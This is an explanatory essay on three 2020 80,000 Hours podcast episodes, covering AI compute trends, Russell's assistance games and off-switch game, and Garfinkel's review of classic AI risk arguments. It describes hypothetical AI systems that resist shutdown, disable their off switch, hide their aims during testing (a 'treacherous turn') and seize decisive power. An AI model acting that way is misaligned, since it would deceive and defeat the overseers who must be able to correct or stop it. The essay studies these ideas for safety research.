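# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's 2020 AI episodes: Danny Hernandez, Stuart Russell and Ben Garfinkel

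## What were the three episodes, and what case for AI risk did they start from?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast publishes long interviews about large global problems and how people might use their careers to solve them. Between 22 May and 9 July 2020 it released three episodes about artificial intelligence (AI). Danny Hernandez, a research scientist at the AI company OpenAI, talked about measuring AI progress. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different way of designing intelligent machines. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe and explained why he no longer found the central one convincing.

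80,000 Hours, which makes the podcast, is a non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. It started in Oxford in 2011 and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life, according to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where their money and working time would help others most.

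### Why the organisation's view of AI mattered

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.) In its description of the Garfinkel episode, 80,000 Hours (2020) attributed millions of dollars of philanthropic spending and many career changes to the arguments for working on AI.

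AI still received a small share of the movement's money. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) put it at about 5% of the grants from Open Philanthropy, the movement's leading grant-maker. In surveys, most members of the movement did not name AI as the top priority. Garfinkel thought that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. But it seemed to him that more people were moving their careers towards AI than towards most other causes, and 80,000 Hours was among the organisations encouraging them.

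A few dozen recruits make a visible difference in a field of a hundred people. For 2020, 80,000 Hours (2020) counted 11 net new "top plan changes", its term for the career changes it valued most, and 188 more that met a lower bar it called "criteria-based". These are the organisation's own counts and cover every cause it recommended, so they give only a rough idea of how much it influenced AI careers.

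The mood inside the movement is harder to establish. In a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after his episode came out, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier the movement's longtermists had thought AI risk was by far the most urgent problem. (Longtermists hold that effects on future generations matter most when deciding what to do.) He remembered that they thought the danger was very high, expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and had short timelines, meaning they expected AI to reach a given level of ability soon. Some wondered whether to recommend a doctorate in machine learning, since by graduation it might be too late to help. Garfinkel warned that he might be exaggerating. One participant replied that the description mostly did not match their experience, while Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said it was closer to his.

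In 2020, staff at 80,000 Hours seem to have expected AGI to arrive later than they do now. In its 2025 announcement that it was narrowing its focus to AGI, the organisation wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. Until January 2026, the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. The organisation now considers AGI more likely to arrive from 2030 to 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

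### The episodes and their moment

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours interviewed Hernandez for episode 78, which came out on 22 May 2020. Hernandez had been a data scientist at Twitch, the video game streaming site, and had then advised Open Philanthropy on forecasting. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) describes his work on OpenAI's Foresight team, which studied broad trends in machine learning. They mainly discussed two of the team's papers, one on the growing amount of computation used to train leading AI systems and the other on the falling amount needed to reach a given result.

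Hernandez wanted the measurements because he thought people arguing about AI were talking past each other. Some had in mind what AI might do one day, while others would discuss only what it could already do and regarded forecasting as unscientific. He also suggested that listeners decide in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could ask whether a 1% chance of AI transforming science within ten years would be enough to make them want to work on it, or whether it would take 10%. He said people can answer that about themselves fairly quickly, even if they can't work out the true probability.

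Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, interviewed Russell for episode 80, released on 22 June. Russell co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook and had recently published *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. Wiblin had only two hours with him, so he opened the episode by summarising the book. He took most of the summary from Shah's newsletter, which he credited. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

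Howie Lempel, also of 80,000 Hours, interviewed Garfinkel for episode 81, released on 9 July. They discussed many of the doubts Garfinkel had raised in his 2018 talk. Garfinkel noted in his forum thread that they had recorded the episode about a year earlier, so around mid-2019. Although he rejected the argument that had brought many people into the field, he still considered AI safety and governance high priorities.

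The field was about to change, and all three guests were judging a technology whose best-known products did not yet exist. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a large language model (a system that learns to predict text), on 28 May 2020, six days after the Hernandez episode. Its first author, Tom Brown, had written one of the two papers discussed in that episode with Hernandez. Most people first encountered such models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2020 AI was best known for recognising images, playing games such as Go, and recommending things to watch or buy. According to Wiblin's summary in the Russell episode, Russell still counted understanding language among the conceptual breakthroughs that general intelligence would need, along with common sense and the ability to build on earlier learning.

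### How machines learn, in brief

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules that the computer follows. In machine learning, they build a network with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, and choose a way to score what it does. Training runs the network repeatedly, adjusting the numbers slightly each time in the direction that improves the score. If the task is to label photographs, the score reflects how many labels are right. If the system has to act, as in a game, the designers usually supply a reward function, a formula that gives points for outcomes such as winning. The designers choose what earns points but not how the system earns them, so it may learn a way that nobody had in mind.

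Russell's example was YouTube's recommendation software, which was scored on engagement, such as viewing time. According to his account in 80,000 Hours' episode notes, some reports said the software had learned to steer people towards more extreme politics because this kept them watching for longer. People with strong, settled opinions are easier to predict, so the software can more reliably find the next video they will click on. The evidence for this was loose, and Wiblin said on air that nobody could be sure how much damage such software had done. Still, it is a mild, everyday example of a failure of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want.

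### The classic arguments

Longtermists' basic reason for looking at AI was that the future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies. Garfinkel sorted the more specific worries into instability, lock-in and accidents. Instability covered the possibility that competition over AI leads to war between great powers. Lock-in covered decisions about AI that fix some feature of society for centuries, for good or ill. Accidents covered powerful systems that do lasting harm because their makers could not get them to behave as intended.

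The classic arguments are about accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, developed them in essays in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Garfinkel worked, set them out most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the interview, Garfinkel and Lempel spent about ten minutes on an overview of Bostrom's case before examining its parts, going by the timings in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

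The argument begins with a machine that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as a human. Few people in this debate doubt that such a machine is physically possible, and Garfinkel granted this in his talk.

Next, the machine soon becomes far more capable than any person. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic reason in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Bostrom put the speed of this process into a schematic equation:

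rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the designing, but once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. The equation shows how an explosion could happen, but it contains no measured quantities, so it can't be used to predict whether one will. If the rise is fast enough, the leading system pulls ahead of every rival and gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.

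The next step in the argument concerns what such a system would do with its abilities. A "goal" here is the outcome that a system steers towards, changing its plans when something gets in the way. Bostrom claimed that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, by which he meant skill at finding means to an end. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it was his reply to the hope that a very intelligent machine would see that harming people is wrong. Such a machine might understand human morality perfectly well and have no tendency to act on it.

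So the designers have to supply a good goal, and the proponents think most goals people could write down are subtly wrong. People want many things, some of which nobody thinks to mention, and a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever its instructions leave out. Garfinkel illustrated this with the field's standard thought experiment. The owner of a paperclip factory receives a superintelligent machine with a slot for a goal, and writes "maximize paperclip production". The machine decides the best plan is to take over all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips. The owner never wanted that, but he can't stop it.

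Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals, even a dull one like this, give a capable agent reason to seek resources and power and to avoid being shut down. More resources help with nearly any project, and a machine that is switched off cannot complete one. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." On this account, a machine could resist its operators without fearing death or being hostile to people, because a shutdown would leave its task undone.

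Bostrom argued that the obvious safeguard, testing the machine first, could fail because of a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak, then pursues different goals once it can no longer be stopped. If a weak system showed its real aims, its operators might correct it or turn it off. A system that can foresee this does better by cooperating until it is strong. The operators would then learn very little from good behaviour in tests, since a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would both pass.

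Together, these steps led Bostrom to think that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, was a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence. They also explain why people in the movement felt they had to act years in advance. Engineers normally learn from failures and fix the next version. They would not get that chance with a system that became powerful quickly, hid its aims and could not be switched off, so someone would have to solve alignment before that system existed.

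Each of the 2020 guests asked a different question about this story. Hernandez asked how fast AI was advancing and what was driving it. Russell accepted that a powerful machine with a fixed and faulty objective would be dangerous, and asked how to build machines differently. Garfinkel asked whether the case for alarm was sound.

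## What drives AI progress, and can it be measured?

Hernandez started from three things that improve AI systems: better algorithms, more data, and more compute. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, was by far the easiest to measure, so his team began there.

### Counting the operations

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Hernandez, Dario Amodei and colleagues estimated how much compute had gone into training about fifteen well-known systems, each of them large for its time. They counted single training runs, which they thought would track the power of the best models more closely than chip speeds or the size of data centres. If a paper described its network in enough detail, they could count the additions and multiplications directly. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the sum is:

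1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 is included because training runs backwards through the network as well as forwards. For papers with less detail, the team multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and usually assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. The two methods agree to within 10% for AlexNet. The team generally aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the rise they found.

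From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, or about tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it doubled about every two years, which roughly matches Moore's law. Hernandez uses that term to mean the long-running tendency of computing power per dollar to double every two years. At the older pace, compute would have grown about sevenfold (2^(5.5/2)) in five and a half years. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the first version of the post, which assumed an 18-month doubling and gave twelvefold.) Better chips therefore explain little of the rise. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use many chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

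Hernandez credits AlexNet with the break in the trend. Earlier image-recognition systems relied on rules that experts had crafted by hand. AlexNet, a neural network, was simpler and took fewer people to build, and he recalled that it beat the older systems by 10 to 15 percentage points. It trained in under a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. He told Koehler that earlier learning systems had never produced results that made people want to keep increasing their investment. After AlexNet, compute was the quickest thing to add, because plenty of graphics cards and cloud computers were already in use for other work, while training a new researcher through a doctorate takes years.

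### The same result for less

Measuring progress in algorithms is harder. Researchers usually report a new record on some test, and an outsider can't easily judge how much a gain from 92% to 93% matters, or whether it came from a better idea or just a bigger network. In the work discussed in the episode as "AI and Efficiency", Hernandez and Tom Brown instead measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had included the right label among its five best guesses in 79.1% of cases. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet had used, so improvements in data didn't affect the measurement.

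In the episode, Hernandez said the later networks needed 25 times less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives a headline figure of 44 times. To match the compute series, the lower figure stops in 2018, when ShuffleNet was the most efficient network. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, raised the gain to 44 times, with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months over the seven years to 2019, while Moore's law would have made computing only 11 times cheaper.

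Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 44-fold gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its makers had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30-fold.

Since researchers had more compute and could do more with each unit of it, Hernandez multiplied the two trends to get what he called effective compute:

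300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Matching the largest systems of 2018 by scaling up 2012 methods would therefore have taken about 7.5 million times the compute available to the largest experiments in 2012. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

Koehler objected that a factor of 25 looked tiny beside a factor of 300,000. Hernandez replied that 25 was a minimum. Machine translation had become about 60 times more efficient in three years, largely because of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The measurement also starts only once somebody has reached a given ability, so it leaves out the advance that made the ability possible. The 25 therefore excludes the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez thought such a breakthrough might cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but he had not measured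 this, and he had data for only a handful of tasks.

### What the trends were good for

Hernandez called the compute trend "a modest update towards more progress", and said even that was not obvious, since progress might slow once the money ran out. He took the trend seriously mainly because nobody knew how much compute an important ability would need. Human brains seemed to him to be mostly chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he noted that people dispute this. If that is right, one more tenfold increase in compute could matter a great deal.

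He also presented the case that progress was slow. Advances as important as the transformer came every few years, not every six months, and researchers were mostly measuring the problems they were already solving. Critics often raised the problem of sample efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a few examples. A game-playing system might need the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of practice. Many useful jobs offer only ten or a hundred examples, so a system that needs millions can't do them. Hernandez gave some weight to both views and advised listeners to do the same.

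He considered Moore's law more important in the long run than the recent surge. Someone in the 1960s who knew that it would continue for decades could have foreseen computers small and cheap enough for everyone to carry. He liked forecasting by extending a trend and considering what might change it, because people who distrust speculation can at least check the trend.

Hernandez recommended deciding in advance what probability would be enough to act on, and also choosing a trigger, an event that would change one's plans. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, had decided to start working on AI policy once a machine beat the best human players at Go. Koehler pointed out that when the event arrives, it may look less impressive than expected. Hernandez agreed, and suggested treating a trigger as an 80 or 90% commitment. People who don't write down a trigger tend to believe afterwards that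 they expected whatever happened.

### Russell's missing ideas

Russell thought a shortage of ideas was holding AI back. In *Human Compatible* he argued that running a badly designed algorithm on a faster computer only produces the wrong answer sooner. He wrote that general intelligence still needed breakthroughs in language, common sense and cumulative learning, the kind that lets physicists build an experiment on centuries of earlier theory. A machine would also have to discover useful high-level actions for itself, so that it could plan a trip abroad without planning each muscle movement, and manage its own thinking by choosing which of countless possible lines of thought to pursue.

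If Russell is right, no one can extend a compute trend to predict when general intelligence will arrive. He often recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Hernandez told Koehler that some old systems stop improving no matter how much compute they get, so only a new algorithm can improve them further. But his measurements could show the effect of an idea only after someone had thought of it.

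### Later measurements

Compute kept growing, though more slowly. Jaime Sevilla and co-authors re-counted the trend and found that compute doubled about every six months between 2012 and mid-2021, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, recommends summarizing the growth as four to five times a year. For leading language models, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Measured in powers of ten, that is about 70% of the pace that Hernandez reported, but still far faster than Moore's law. Most of the growth still comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

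Hernandez guessed that algorithms were improving faster in language than in vision, and he appears to have been right, at least according to the first large estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 230 models and found that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, twice as fast as in the AlexNet measurement, for a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the transformer alone was worth nearly two years of progress.

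More recent work casts doubt on what such a figure means. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half. Together the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding published estimates for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

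The missing gains appeared when the researchers made the networks larger. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of language network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and it kept growing. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data.

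This complicates the effective-compute calculation. Hernandez measured a 25-fold gain on networks that needed no more compute than AlexNet, then applied it to systems that used up to 300,000 times as much. If the gain from an algorithm grows with compute, the multiplier isn't fixed, and nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of ideas and hardware. Gundlach and colleagues add that the rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with an ordinary transformer.

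Their evidence has a large gap, because the biggest networks they trained had under 30 million parameters and they extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but not conclusive, and guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers better data and the later stages of training as well as new algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 16- to 60-fold a year by looking only at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, as Hernandez did. With estimates this far apart, the safest conclusion is that the compute needed for a given result falls several-fold a year.

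Data, which Hernandez deliberately held constant, may account for much of this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes to language models since GPT-2 (2019) with changes to their training text. The early collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later ones draw on the whole web, and their makers train separate systems to pick out the text most likely to help. Improvements in data made more difference than improvements in the models, though Patel and Han caution against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

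### Machines that do the research

Hernandez's three factors included researchers only indirectly, through the algorithms they invented. This matters once AI systems can do the research themselves, because better systems would then find better algorithms and data, which would improve the systems again. This is I. J. Good's 1965 argument applied to software alone, and people now call the result a software intelligence explosion.

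Such a loop might speed up or die out. In the usual model, as Epoch AI explains, the outcome depends on a single number that measures how well extra research effort turns into extra software progress. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, the loop dies out. Published estimates are very rough and fall on both sides of 1. Some of them also assume that software improves only about threefold a year, and a faster rate would make continued acceleration seem more likely.

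Automated research would also remove the imbalance that Hernandez thought was behind the surge after 2012, when companies could buy chips faster than universities could train researchers. If AI systems can do research, companies can also add research labour by buying more chips.

How far this could go depends partly on the findings about scale. If an idea shows its value only in a very large training run, automated researchers will still have to wait for the compute to test it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes this argument against expecting AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

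### Where the missing abilities came from

Language is the clearest test of Russell's list of breakthroughs still to come, and progress there took both ideas and scale. The main idea, the transformer, already existed when he wrote his book. Hernandez and Amodei had included the transformer paper in an appendix to their 2018 post, among important results that used little compute. Training the transformer took only about 16 times as much compute as training AlexNet. Later progress came mostly from making transformers bigger and using better data, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that enlarging the older LSTMs would have achieved far less. Russell was right that compute achieves little without the right algorithm. But when he put language on his list, a design that could learn it was already two years old and needed to be much bigger.

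Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly resemble Russell's idea of a system that can manage its own thinking. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Since then the best scores on Epoch AI's index of AI ability have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. This advance began with a new training method, and the resulting models use extra compute each time they answer. It is debatable whether they are what Russell had in mind, since he was describing a general skill of deciding what is worth thinking about.

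AI agents, which carry out long jobs on their own, have to break the work into steps. This is part of what Russell meant by discovering actions. Gundlach and colleagues didn't study agents, so their experiments don't show whether that skill came from larger models, new training methods or the software around the models.

There is less evidence of progress on cumulative learning or on sample efficiency, which Hernandez told listeners to watch. The speaker in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI* doubts that AI systems have become much better at learning from little data in recent years. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on more and better data, which makes systems more useful but doesn't enable them to learn from fewer examples.

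## Would a machine that is unsure what people want be safer?

Russell expected researchers to find the ideas that AI still lacked, and he wanted them to change how they design machines before that happened. Most AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed, fully specified objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the ends as given. Statisticians who minimise a loss function and economists who maximise utility work in much the same way.

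The objective is the weak point because it can leave out something people care about. Russell calls this "the King Midas problem", after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could run and scored them on the speed of their centre of mass. The creatures that scored highest were enormously tall trees that fell over.

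What Russell calls the gorilla problem is about power. Gorillas survive only if people let them, because people are more intelligent, and people could end up in the same position with machines. They might not be able to switch off a machine with a bad objective, because being switched off would stop it from achieving that objective and it might therefore resist. Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious, and he chose not to rest it on an intelligence explosion. He thought the explosion argument looked correct in the abstract, but returns might diminish, and people would still have to agree to build any chips the machine designed.

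### Machines that change their users

Russell's main real-world example was recommendation software such as YouTube's, which he thought changed its users to make their clicks easier to predict. He admitted his account was "totally hypothetical", because he had never seen the companies' code. He blamed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats whatever raises its score. He wanted companies to keep it out of recommendation software and to test that software on groups of users first, much as drug companies run trials.

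Simulations support the mechanism. Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues found in 2022 that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could shift the preferences of simulated users. Evidence about real users is weaker. Muhammad Haroon and co-authors ran 100,000 automated accounts on YouTube, and those that watched right-wing videos got a growing share of suggestions from extreme channels. But Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans and found no sign that recommendations were the reason people watched far-right videos. In experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and co-authors varied the recommendations that nearly 9,000 people received, with little short-term effect on their political opinions. Effects that build up over years remain possible, but these results don't support the claim that YouTube's software radicalised people on a large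 scale.

### Would people fix the problem anyway?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has cited Russell as an expert who isn't worried about AI, but Russell called this a misunderstanding. Russell said Pinker thinks modern societies care so much about safety that engineers will deal with any problems. He responded with the example of Chernobyl, and compared Pinker's reasoning to telling people at the scene of an accident not to call an ambulance because somebody will.

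Russell had a similar argument online with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. Russell brought up Facebook's use of clicks, and LeCun replied that the company had stopped using them. Russell asked why, and the reason was that clicks were the wrong objective.

Wiblin put a stronger case, taken from Rohin Shah, that if AI improves gradually, researchers will see the failures and correct them properly. Russell thought this would probably happen, and described himself as an optimist. But he pointed out that drug regulation took about a hundred years to go from its first catastrophes to a working approval process. He also said a middle-sized accident could stall AI, as he thought Chernobyl had stalled nuclear power, which barely grew for 25 years.

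### The assistance game

Russell's alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a rule that a robot must protect itself. Russell's machine doesn't need this rule, because it has a reason to keep itself working only when that helps people.

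Learning preferences from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it, while the inverse starts with behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. Russell's example was someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An observer sees at once that the person is getting cash. If the person then steps back and does it all again, the observer might suspect an attempt to beat the withdrawal limit. A camera crew nearby would suggest that the person is acting in a film. In one common version, the machine does this with Bayes' rule:

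P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Watching has its limits, though. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the person a player too. (Russell was one of the colleagues, and researchers now call these games assistance games.) They define the game as

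M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible preferences, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward when the true preference is θ. P₀ is the starting distribution over states and preferences, and γ discounts later rewards. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Both receive more reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither has to be told to do so.

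In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that they are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

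*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies another weakness of learning from people who act as if they were alone. If every action that suits the person's true goal also suits some other goal, the robot can never be certain which goal is the true one, even when the person makes no mistakes.

Large games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the human did teach, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as lessons.

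### The off switch in numbers

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduced the shutdown problem to one decision. A machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving a person the chance to switch it off.

Suppose the machine gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and never errs, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

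0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The incentive to wait shrinks as the machine becomes surer that the action is good:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, faultless human | Machine waits while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
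| 1 | 10 | 10 | never gains by waiting |

In this example, the machine defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. People would sometimes want this limit on deference. The paper describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and nobody would give the toddler an off switch.

The paper also models people who err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

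Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If lightning hit the switch at random, π′ would be zero, so the machine would have no reason to leave the switch exposed to lightning.

A machine made as uncertain as possible would be bad at choosing what to do, and worse when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem that way. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people aren't fully rational, a machine without any uncertainty will disable its off switch.

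### When the machine has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the person is the machine's only source of information, which the paper lists as an important limitation. A machine that could find out whether the action was worth +10 or −10 without asking anyone would get 6 on average. If it expected to learn this later, it would have a reason to avoid shutdown now. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

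A machine that ended up with the right preferences would do no harm. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine that doesn't. It is sure that people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, is told red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

Russell replied in the same post that a machine could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He added that if its final estimate of human preferences were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. Even a machine with a perfect rule wouldn't let anyone correct it,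 though nobody would need to. Russell's 99.9% figure measures the error by how much benefit people lose, so it doesn't address the main worry that omitting one small thing from the objective might make them lose almost all of it.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a simple bug could have a similar effect. His machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever people tell it. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the result is −50. These cases lower the average by 2.5, and the other cases raise it by at most 1.9, so people would do better never to start the machine.

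A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding obedience raises the average to 0.9, unless the machine can avoid situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down also fails, because a machine without the fault would then shut down needlessly.

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. He also thought that the inventors of assistance games had never claimed to solve the problem under Carey's assumptions. But Carey's argument is stronger when it comes to off switches. People need an off switch most when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having got everything else right.

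In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Gleave extended the off-switch game to many rounds and found that a machine can stop deferring to people even without any bugs. If a person rejects the first of two possible actions and says "shut off", the machine does better to stay on and propose the second. Letting people say "wait" as well solves this. Asking also takes up people's time, so a useful assistant will sometimes act without permission, for example when picking up a mug. The disobedient machines in these examples usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with what the person had rejected. Freedman and Gleave think such behaviour might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

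### Which preferences, and whose?

People often act against their own interests, which makes it hard to learn what they want by watching them. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes. For example, someone who loses at chess may have played badly or may have meant to lose. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple, such as that everything people do is exactly what they want. The machine therefore needs assumptions about human error that it can't get from behaviour alone. 80,000 Hours adds in its episode notes that the machine also has to guess whether people have rejected an option or never thought of it.

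Russell agreed that people don't always do what they prefer. They are damaging the climate, he said, though they don't want an uninhabitable planet. He suggested that machines could get a general idea of human preferences from books, including novels, and refine it for each person. Critics say this only replaces the problem of specifying preferences with the problem of specifying a rule for learning them. Russell compared this objection to dismissing a square-root algorithm because it isn't the answer to a particular calculation. The comparison is partly fair, but mathematicians can prove that a square-root algorithm is correct, and nobody has an equivalent proof for a theory of human error.

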